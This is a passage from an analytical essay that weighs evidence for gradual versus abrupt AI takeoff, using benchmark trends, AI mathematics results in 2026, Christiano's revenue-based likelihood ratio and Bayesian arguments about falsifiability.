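| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 0 |
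| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 144.3 | 0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.2 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 161 | 1 |

None of these models is more than about two months ahead. They are close partly because Epoch AI fitted its slope to the same models, but a leap of even one year would stand out. The first reasoning models look more abrupt when compared with earlier progress. Between September and December 2024 the index gained six points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate of 8 points a year. That put o1 about six months ahead of the pace set before 2024. Even this overstates the jump, because o1-mini was a small model and its score is uncertain by several points.

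A bend in the trend can add up to a large gain without any discontinuity. Two years after April 2024, an index rising by 15 points a year is 14 points above where the old rate would have taken it, which equals 21 months of progress at the old rate. No single model accounted for that gain. It's unclear whether there was a sharp bend. Epoch AI notes that its method looks for one breaking point, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous. In its later comparison, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as two straight lines.

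### The largest departures since late 2025

The most striking recent advance on METR's series came in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.5 was still the leading model in January, when Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

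Going from a five-hour horizon to a 12-hour one takes about one and a quarter doublings, which is eight months of progress at METR's long-run rate and about five and a half at the rate since 2023. Opus 4.6 was therefore three to six months ahead of the trend from Opus 4.5. This gap may be partly noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66. Two months later the longest horizon was about 17 hours, in line with the recent trend from 12.

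The strongest evidence of a further change comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks from August 2026 with access to scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen faster since October 2025 than before. METR's best estimate was that they had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research explains much of the speed-up.

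Observers disagree about whether this was a faster trend or a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old speed. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper trend. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination of the two also fits well, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

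Outsiders can't settle how far Anthropic's recent progress departed from its earlier trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But on every account, the departure is smaller than several years of progress. If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress at its earlier rate in one year, it ended that year about one year ahead of the old trend, and it got there through a series of models.

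How far the speed-up extends beyond Anthropic is also uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index rose by 8.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 14 or 15 points a year, the same rate as before. Either progress in public models had not sped up by June, or the acceleration was mostly in models that the public had not yet seen.

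### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

No result looks more like a jump than what happened in mathematics a few months later. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

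Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

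AI Impacts' method does not work well on this record. Before September, AI had solved none of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include both Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Because the earlier rate was zero, the method can't convert two solutions into years of progress.

One could instead try to place the proof on METR's scale by supposing that it would have taken human experts 1,000 working years, or about two million hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 17 hours takes 17 doublings, or about six years at the rate since 2023. AI would have done it in seven months, more than five years ahead of the trend. That would be a clear discontinuity, but smaller than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump.

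But the comparison is badly flawed. A 50% horizon describes tasks that an AI completes half the time, whereas the Riemann proof was a single success. OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or advanced only about 9% of them. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a feat in mathematics can't be inferred from a trend in software.

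Alpöge also had a large part in the proof. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he redirected the work, which had begun in a simpler setting, towards one that offered a chance of combining two ideas. Claude's crucial suggestion came late in the argument. The proof shows what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together, but the model would need to be more capable to do it alone.

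A steadily improving model can also produce a burst of solved problems. Epoch AI's index of mathematics tests assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + eᵍ), where g is the gap between the problem's difficulty and the model's ability. Take 4,000 equally hard problems, and let the gap close by one unit with each new model:

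| Gap | Chance of solving each problem | Problems solved out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 72 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 190 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 477 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,076 |

Ability rises by the same amount with each model, but the number of solutions more than doubles. If the developer tries the problems only with the third model and publishes all the solutions on one day, the public total goes from zero to 477 that day. Real problems differ in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual, but a famous problem still goes from unsolved to solved in a day even if the solvers have improved smoothly.

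Mathematics may also have passed a threshold that other fields have not. A model can propose many proofs, and a program such as Lean can immediately reject the invalid ones, which makes both training and search much easier. If so, we would expect AI performance to improve sharply in mathematics and change little in work that is harder to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence of this pattern, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. OpenAI's mathematics results appeared in the same months. The comparison is imperfect, since the model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts may not have been the one most employees used. Even so, a sudden leap in general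 ability should have made everyday research work easier too.

The most likely explanation is therefore a steep trend that reached a very visible milestone, in a field that suits AI unusually well. Two companies reached it within a few months of each other, which fits shared progress better than a secret breakthrough by one of them. Epoch AI had also found that progress on mathematics tests was accelerating by April. But its tests consist of questions with known answers, and no graded scale connects those to the Riemann hypothesis, so a real jump in mathematical ability during the summer of 2026 remains possible.

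The results do support part of what Yudkowsky said in 2021 about the effects of AI progress. Someone who judged AI by the famous problems it had solved would have seen no progress in August and a transformed field by December, even if ability had risen smoothly throughout. Christiano's assumption that impact follows capability fairly closely therefore did not hold up well in mathematics. The economy as a whole might not change so suddenly, because most work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

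### How measures and releases distort the picture

A composite index is a good test for a leap in general ability, but it tends to hide a leap in a single field. If a new model makes a huge leap on one benchmark out of 40 and ordinary gains on the rest, its overall score will rise only slightly faster than usual.

How gradual progress looks also depends on the chart's scale. METR's horizons form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up is a doubling. On an ordinary chart, the same numbers stay near zero until 2024 and then rise steeply. Both charts are accurate, but only the logarithmic one makes it easy to see whether the rate of doubling has changed. Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, so a gain of ten points near the top may represent more or less ability than ten points near the bottom. Its straight line therefore doesn't prove that ability rose at a constant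 rate.

AI progress looks less dramatic on real work than on benchmarks. Naam found that time horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse when tasks are messy.

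Release dates can make progress look more or less gradual than it was. A company whose best model improves by the same amount every week will seem to advance in jumps if it releases a model every six months, but almost smoothly if it releases one every three weeks. Frequent releases can also make progress seem faster than it is, because each one adds another record to the chart. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in daily values between releases, and its main conclusions did not change. METR doesn't test every model, which can make the next one it measures look like a more sudden advance than it was. By May 2026, it had published no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

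A harder problem is that public data omits unreleased models. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the apparent jump at Mythos looks more gradual, so public data had made progress seem more abrupt than it was. Secrecy could also hide abrupt progress. Companies often keep a model for weeks or months before release, so a two-week surge inside a company would look from outside like one more model in the series. The public record can show that no such surge put a company several years ahead of its rivals, but not that progress was smooth every month inside every company.

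### The sense in which progress was gradual

Progress was gradual in the sense that matters most for the dispute, because no single advance in general ability equaled several years of progress at the earlier rate. On the broad measures, the largest departures from the trend equaled between a few months and a year of progress. The evidence is strong up to the spring of 2026 and weaker afterwards, because METR's tasks became too easy and the leading companies had better models than the public could test.

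AI progress did not keep a constant pace from 2019 to 2026. It accelerated in 2024 and may have accelerated again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. Its visible results were not always gradual either, in mathematics, for example. The likelihood ratio should therefore compare how well each hypothesis predicts a trend that steepened without multi-year leaps, rather than "seven years of steady progress".

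## The calculation from AI revenue and investment

Benchmarks measure how capable AI is, but not how much it affects the world. In about 2023, Christiano proposed measuring that effect in money, and used the result to calculate how far the record to date should lower credence in abrupt takeoff. He wrote in an online discussion that most people in the AI safety community expect growth to become explosive eventually, so their disagreement is about how much AI will affect the economy before then.

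### Six factors of ten

In a slow takeoff, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so their revenue must first pass every smaller figure. In an abrupt takeoff, they earn less than that when takeoff starts, though it is unclear how much less. Christiano's plausible range runs from $10 million a year, for a takeoff that starts with something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion a year, just short of what slow takeoff requires.

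Christiano gave equal probability to each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Under that assumption, takeoff is as likely to begin when AI earns between $10 million and $100 million a year as when it earns between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

Suppose AI revenue has reached R dollars a year and takeoff has not begun. If takeoff is going to be abrupt, its starting point must lie somewhere between R and $10 trillion. Because $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars, that leaves 13 − log₁₀ R of the original six factors of ten, and the probability of getting this far without a takeoff is

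(13 − log₁₀ R) ÷ 6

On slow takeoff the same probability is one. The likelihood ratio against abrupt takeoff is therefore

6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ R)

Christiano guessed that general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Revenue at that level uses up two of the six factors of ten, which leaves four and gives a ratio of 6/4, or 1.5. The ratio rises to 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. At $10 trillion no factors are left and the formula divides by zero, because abrupt takeoff as Christiano specified it can't follow an AI industry that large.

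He later offered a more generous version, conceding that his usual test leaves the question open until AI revenue reaches about $100 trillion a year, so the range could extend that far. The range then covers seven factors of ten, and the ratio becomes 7 ÷ (14 − log₁₀ R).

### The revenue of 2026

Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI earned $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Their combined revenue was $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion a year at the same pace.

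Christiano's category also includes systems from other companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year by August. This is the best available figure for his calculation, but it is less certain than the two companies' own results. The table gives the ratio for both the market estimate and the companies' results, and uses You and Bye's figures for earlier years.

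| Date and what is counted | Revenue per year | Ratio, range up to $10 trillion | Ratio, range up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Christiano's guess | $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.1 billion | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.5 billion | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic | $108 billion | 3.1 | 2.4 |
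| August 2026, all generative AI | $200 billion | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Not yet reached | $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |
| Not yet reached | $10 trillion | none | 7 |

Someone who began with even odds between abrupt and slow takeoff would now give abrupt takeoff a 22% probability, or 28% with the wider range. The ratios are cumulative, so a reader who already applied Christiano's factor of 1.5 in 2023 should apply only a further factor of 2.4 today.

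Errors in the revenue figures matter little. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. Switching between these figures only moves the ratio for the two companies between 3.1 and 3.2. According to You and Bye, when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share. Correcting for this difference would have a similarly small effect.

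Christiano suspected that cost would be a more reliable measure than revenue, since revenue depends on incidental details such as whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on its $10 billion of revenue, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so its costs were about $20.9 billion. At this rate, the two companies together spend about $154 billion a year, which gives a ratio of 3.3.

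Investment is still rising. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023.

### The half-life of tritium

The even spread is harder to accept than the arithmetic. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, gave the main reply in the discussion. He pointed out that conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to infer that the half-life is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe. Physicists work out the half-life from other things they know about nuclei, and they don't trust conservation of energy any less because it can't provide the answer.

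Byrnes believed that language models were not an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that no early form existed yet. To him, asking a believer in fast takeoff how much language models would earn was therefore like asking how much tritium would earn. The believer would base the answer on what the models can do and how large the relevant markets are, not on views about takeoff. Adam Scholl, another participant in these debates, similarly remembers the old argument as a claim that rapid self-improvement with few or no humans involved was plausible, not that earlier systems would be useless.

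Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does imply a limit on what earlier AI can do. If systems that fall short of AGI transform the world first, takeoff was slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. So anyone who expects a fast takeoff, he argued, must believe that something will keep the earlier systems' impact below roughly $10 trillion a year. He asked Byrnes where he thought the impact would level off, and on what principle it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

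Byrnes suggested that such AI might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press and then plateau. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but it would hardly change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano described another view he considered realistic, that AGI is so close that earlier systems won't have time to become that large. He would disagree with someone who holds this view mostly about timing.

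Christiano is right that abrupt takeoff limits how much revenue AI could earn beforehand. But this doesn't imply that probability is spread evenly below the limit, and Christiano conceded that the whole update might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, if that is the range a believer in abrupt takeoff considers improbable. Byrnes's analogy therefore undermines the figure of 3.5. It doesn't show that revenue is irrelevant, because a large enough AI industry would contradict abrupt takeoff, whereas no half-life for tritium would contradict conservation of energy. Whether a theory should have a lower prior probability because it allows so many outcomes is a separate question.

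The two men were also discussing something slightly different from abrupt takeoff. Byrnes defined a fast takeoff as one that comes less than two years after the basic workings of AGI become widely known. That includes takeoffs far longer than a few weeks, which allow more time for revenue to grow during them.

### Who expected so little revenue?

The calculation depends heavily on the lower end of the range. Byrnes observed that the translation industry alone was reportedly worth about $60 billion a year, and that tourists were already using a poor online translator in the 1990s. He thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI could never earn $1 billion a year. If he is right, Christiano gave two of the six factors of ten to a prediction that hardly anyone held, and revenue growth through those two should not lower credence in abrupt takeoff. Byrnes admitted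 that he was guessing what people would have said earlier.

The next table shows how far the ratio falls if the range starts higher, with revenue at $200 billion.

| Lowest revenue at which takeoff might begin | Ratio, range up to $10 trillion | Ratio, range up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| $1 billion | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| $10 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |

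The right row depends on which version of abrupt takeoff is being tested. The first row fits Yudkowsky's 2008 basement scenario. By 2021 he could imagine a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry before takeoff, and a row nearer the bottom of the table fits that view. The revenue record is therefore moderately strong evidence against the basement scenario and weak evidence against Yudkowsky's later version.

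Christiano disagreed that early success was so predictable, because he thought it was far from obvious beforehand that a network trained to imitate people would be able to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He did not know what the limits of such systems were, so he preferred a broad distribution. That is a reasonable way to represent his own uncertainty, but a likelihood ratio against someone else's theory should use the probabilities that person would have given.

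### Which AI counts

Christiano counted "general and giant" deep learning systems, and acknowledged that others might choose a different category. He wanted a class of systems that benefit strongly from scale, so that doubling the computing power more than doubles the economic value.

Figures for 2025 show that the choice makes a large difference. *Reconciling enterprise AI revenue 2025* compares four measures of the AI market, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, and attributes the gap to differences in what each one counts. On Christiano's original range, the smallest would give a ratio of 2.5. The sum of AI vendors' disclosed revenues, $100–135 billion, would give about 3. The market researcher IDC's figure for spending on AI solutions, $307 billion, would give 4. Gartner's forecast for all AI spending, the largest of the four, would give more than 7.

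A still wider category would make the calculation absurd. Pocket calculators also automate human thinking, as Byrnes remarked, and if all software counted, the world would have used up most of the range long before deep learning. At the other extreme, if only early forms of AGI count and none exists, revenue is zero and the ratio is one. The choice of category can therefore change the result completely, while bookkeeping errors hardly affect it. Which category is right depends on whether today's systems are the ones that will lead to takeoff.

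Christiano thought that deep learning's success at real cognitive work and its rapid growth in revenue and investment were nearly certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world. He gave them a probability of about 25% if not, and called that figure generous. These probabilities imply a likelihood ratio of at least 4. His own credence that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%. That is a change in odds from 1:3 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. A ratio of 4 would have raised his credence to 57%.

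This estimate concerns which kind of AI will transform the world, so it bears only indirectly on how quickly that will happen. The more likely today's systems are to lead to takeoff, the more their revenue matters and the less plausible it is that an undiscovered kind of AI will suddenly overtake them.

Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by the abilities of language models had to change their mind, but he doubted that the revenue gave them any further reason to. In 2023, $1 billion was tiny compared with an information technology industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and less than companies spent on support contracts for Linux. Revenue of $200 billion is no longer tiny by that comparison. His point about overlap still holds, because companies pay for AI largely for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Multiplying a ratio for smooth benchmarks by a ratio for high revenue would therefore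 count much of the same evidence twice.

A reader who can't decide between Christiano and Byrnes can combine them. Suppose she puts half of her credence in abrupt takeoff on versions with Christiano's even spread, where AI had a 28% chance of reaching $200 billion first, and half on versions like Byrnes's, where she thinks reaching that figure was nearly certain. The average probability is then 64%, and the ratio against abrupt takeoff is about 1.6.

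Versions like Byrnes's would now make up 78% of her remaining credence in abrupt takeoff, up from half. Further growth would therefore change her credence little for some time. Revenue of $1 trillion would raise her total ratio only to 1.7, assuming Byrnes's version allows for that much.

### What slow takeoff implied

The calculation also gives the evidence a probability of one under slow takeoff, which is correct only if the evidence is described narrowly. AI revenue must pass $200 billion before a slow takeoff, but slow takeoff did not imply that revenue would get there by 2026 or grow more than fourfold in 2025. Christiano's 2021 guess about OpenAI's Codex implied revenue of less than about $200 million a year by 2026. But You and Bye suggest that coding agents drove the surge in revenue that began in late 2025. Christiano's guess concerned a single product, but it shows that believers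 in slow takeoff did not foresee the speed of growth either.

So the ratio should be based on the level revenue has reached, not on the date. The date is better evidence of how soon powerful AI will come than of how abruptly it will come.

Revenue has also climbed less evenly than capability. According to You and Bye, OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold of usefulness in late 2025, in which case growth could soon slow again. They call the longer-run growth of the two companies' combined revenue remarkably robust, but individual products became useful enough to sell rather suddenly. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that impact can jump while capability rises smoothly, although the jumps so far have been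 in sales of tens of billions of dollars at most.

Christiano acknowledged the awkward fact that, under his method, no comparable evidence could ever favour abrupt takeoff. He compared this to a disagreement between Alice, who thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob, who thinks it will end at some random moment before then. Every hour the world survives makes Bob's view less likely.

This does not break the rule that expected credence must stay the same, because the world could have ended early. With even odds and Christiano's original range, there was a 36% chance that an abrupt takeoff would begin before revenue reached $200 billion. That would have proved Bob's counterpart right, raising credence in abrupt takeoff to 100%, but too late for the evidence to be useful. In the other 64% of cases, credence falls to 22%, so the average is still 50%.

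Christiano's remark is also a little too strong. If AI became far more capable while its revenue stalled at, say, $300 billion, slow takeoff would begin to look unlikely, and some of its lost credence would shift to abrupt takeoff. Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are far too little evidence of such a stall.

### The output test has not begun

A different objection appeared in 2025, in an online discussion started by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Yudkowsky had admitted he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to Einstein's. One participant asked what this had to do with takeoff. Christiano had defined slow takeoff by a four-year doubling of world output, but no such doubling had happened, and AI had not even had a discernible effect on output. In that sense takeoff had not started, so people had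 had little chance to observe whether it would be slow.

You and Bye put the 2026 revenue of the whole generative AI market at around one-thousandth of the world economy. If all of that revenue had been a net addition to output in one year, it would have raised growth by about a tenth of a percentage point. Even if AI were worth ten times what customers pay for it, it would have added only about one point, far short of the 19% annual growth that a four-year doubling requires.

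Scholl made the same point about recursive self-improvement. He said it was not yet possible, so there was little evidence about how fast it would be. That is less true now, since METR thinks AI's contribution to research explains much of Anthropic's faster progress in 2026. But AI that speeds up a laboratory's work is still far from the closed loop that the abrupt hypothesis describes.

The objection doesn't undermine Christiano's revenue calculation, because it concerns the period before growth becomes explosive. But the objection does show how much of the relevant evidence is still to come. AI has covered more than two thirds of the distance from $10 million to $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale, but only 2% in dollars.

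Data on economic output may never settle whether takeoff will be abrupt. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI before world output starts to accelerate. It also describes plausible slow takeoffs with fast economic growth and plausible fast takeoffs with slow growth.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from AI's small economic effect. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* reviews an essay about how bad policy obstructs growth. The reviewer became more open to discontinuous takeoff, because AI might not transform the economy much until it is capable of taking over the world. A reply pointed out that if obstacles hold back AI's economic effects, one should expect a slow takeoff with little economic effect, since the obstacles don't make AI's abilities improve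 any faster. The reply is right about capability, but such a takeoff would still catch most of the world unprepared, as the reviewer says.

The evidence moved Christiano's own credences in both directions. In comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability that output would double in one year before it had doubled over four from 30% to between 40% and 50%. But he put almost all of that probability on borderline cases, and his probability for sudden leaps had fallen below 10%.

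The level of AI revenue in 2026 counts against abrupt takeoff, but its growth favours fast continuous takeoff over slow. In a simple model that adds AI output to human output, takeoff meets Christiano's test for slow takeoff if AI output grows threefold a year, but not if it grows fivefold. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a pace of nearly fivefold a year.

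That pace may well not last until AI output rivals human output. Anthropic's growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Christiano also expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would bring economic gains forward and slow the takeoff. He gave about a 30% chance that takeoff would be unambiguously slow merely because AI still needs people for longer tasks. Another participant thought the gain from working together was too small to matter, and said this was the point that would change their mind.

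Christiano thought tens of trillions of dollars in revenue before transformative AI would make slow takeoff very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he said, whether takeoff would be slow would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI. He estimated that investors at the time valued AGI in the low hundreds of billions in total. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If those valuations count as part of what AI has produced, its economic effect is already several times larger than its revenue, and a slow takeoff by Christiano's test is easier to imagine.

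## Whether a model that forbids nothing early on deserves a lower prior

A threshold model can be true whether AI stagnates for a decade, improves every year or earns a trillion dollars, as long as the threshold still lies ahead. Critics object that no earlier observation can then count against the model, so its first real test would be the takeoff itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his coauthors have a stake in the answer, because they run an AI company and their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

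### Three complaints in one word

People who call a model unfalsifiable may mean that it is false, that nobody can test it until it is too late, or that its believers don't change their minds when they should. None of these complaints implies the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Many true theories would be untestable at some places or times. The online discussion *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect* collects examples. People who had spent their whole lives in an underground bunker would see things fall, but would never see two objects attract each other. They would find Newton's theory of gravity strange, complicated and impossible to check. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view, and astronomers will have no evidence that billions of them exist.

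However, the discussion asked for theories we now know to be correct, so its examples can't show how often untestable theories are true. The philosopher John Norton gives a more balanced pair of examples in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. For most of the history of atomism, its supporters had to say that atoms were too small to detect. Nineteenth-century spiritualists said much the same about their invisible spirits. Norton thinks the lack of detectable evidence was a good reason to be concerned about atoms, but not to dismiss them.

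Being untestable early on limits how confident anyone can become in a threshold model. If no early observation could lower credence in the model, then by conservation of expected evidence, none could raise it either.

A theory can also be hard to test either because its predictions are beyond the reach of experiment or because it is flexible enough to fit any evidence. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, was worried about the second problem. Symmetry's *Falsifiability and physics* explains that he had in mind theories such as Freudian psychology, which were vague or flexible enough to absorb all the available evidence. String theory has the first problem, because it concerns lengths too small for any foreseeable experiment. Abrupt takeoff has some of both. Its main prediction, a takeoff of hours to weeks, is definite but can't be tested until the takeoff starts, while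 its predictions about the years before that are flexible.

### Two places for a penalty

A model can lose credence before the evidence comes in, through a low prior, or afterwards, through a low likelihood.

There is no general rule that a model should have a lower prior because it forbids less. A low prior is appropriate when a model needs many assumptions or has little support. If a theory needs four independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true, its prior is only 24%. But a model that predicts little often needs few assumptions. "The die will land on an even number" is vaguer than "the die will land on four", and more probable. Likewise, it is more probable that a threshold lies somewhere ahead than that it lies at a particular level of ability.

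Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about slow takeoff's assumptions. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that slow takeoff requires a particular kind of AI, general enough to double the world economy in four years but unable to build a better AI during that time. He calls this "asking for a specific miracle". His description is uncharitable, since Christiano expects AI to improve throughout the four years, but slow takeoff does make assumptions too.

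The penalty for vagueness arises in the likelihood, without anyone having to add it. The physicist David MacKay set out the arithmetic in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a model has a setting that its supporters have not fixed. The probability it gives to the data is an average over all the values the setting might take, which is roughly

probability of the data ≈ fit at the best setting × Occam factor

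The Occam factor is the share of a model's original range of settings that still fits once the data are in. This share is small for a model that could have fitted almost anything, because its original range was wide.

A dice example shows why a vague model should be penalized only through its likelihood, and not also through a lower prior. A box holds 600 ordinary dice and 600 trick dice that always land on four. A woman draws one at random, rolls it and gets a four. If she rolled every die in the box once, the trick dice would produce 600 fours and the ordinary dice about 100. The chance that she is holding an ordinary die is therefore 100 in 700, or 14%. The likelihood ratio of six to one against the ordinary dice already accounts for their allowing six results when trick dice allow only one.

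If she had also cut the ordinary die's prior odds by a factor of six because it seemed suspiciously flexible, she would have put its probability at 1 in 37, or less than 3%. Repeating the draw many times would show that this is too low, because one four in seven comes from an ordinary die. Her mistake would be counting the die's flexibility twice. A lower prior would be right only if she had some other reason for it, such as having seen that the box held fewer ordinary dice.

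The Occam factor appears if the trick dice vary. Suppose 100 of them always land on one, 100 always land on two, and so on up to six. The kind that always lands on four fits a roll of four best, but it makes up only a sixth of the trick dice. The Occam factor is therefore 1/6, and a four is exactly as probable from the trick dice as a group as from the ordinary dice. A single four is then no evidence about which sort of die she has. If a second roll also gives a four, the two rolls together favor a trick die by six to one. In the same way, vagueness counts against a model at first, but the model can recover if one version of it keeps fitting the evidence.

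Suppose that in 2019 there were four possible records of AI progress for the years to 2026: stagnation, gradual progress, at least one multi-year leap, or a takeoff. A threshold model assigned each a probability of 25%, and a rival assigned gradual progress 75%. Since progress was gradual, the evidence now favors the rival by a factor of three. The factor would be only four even if the rival had been certain of gradual progress. But if the threshold model's supporters had assigned gradual progress 60%, because they expected trends to hold until the threshold, the factor against the original rival would be only 1.25. These numbers are invented, but they show that the penalty for vagueness can be calculated and is fairly modest.

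Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning, which is why he counted GPT-3 as evidence for his rivals' views. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, a 2021 discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman and others, he warned that views making narrow predictions also risk losing credence, and that the rival views would lose more if GPT-4 failed to scale impressively than they had gained from GPT-3. He would not have been terribly surprised if GPT-4 had kept to the benchmark trend without seeming much smarter in conversation. GPT-4 turned out to be much better than GPT-3, including in conversation, so by his reasoning the rival views gained a little more credence.

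Someone who believes in abrupt takeoff can avoid the likelihood penalty by adopting ordinary trend forecasts for every year before the threshold. The likelihood ratio is then one, so gradual progress doesn't change the odds between the two views. This is legitimate if they adopted the forecasts in advance, but if they did so only after seeing the record, they fitted the model to the evidence and can't count the fit in its favor. Either way, the remaining dispute is about the prior. The choice between "the trend continues" and "the trend continues until it reaches a threshold" depends only on how good the argument for the threshold is.

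### Who has to argue

According to Riley Harris's summary, the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Thorstad applies this to the claim that a self-improving AI would become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within months or years at most. He thinks the arguments for this claim are not good enough, and that we should consider it unlikely unless stronger evidence appears.

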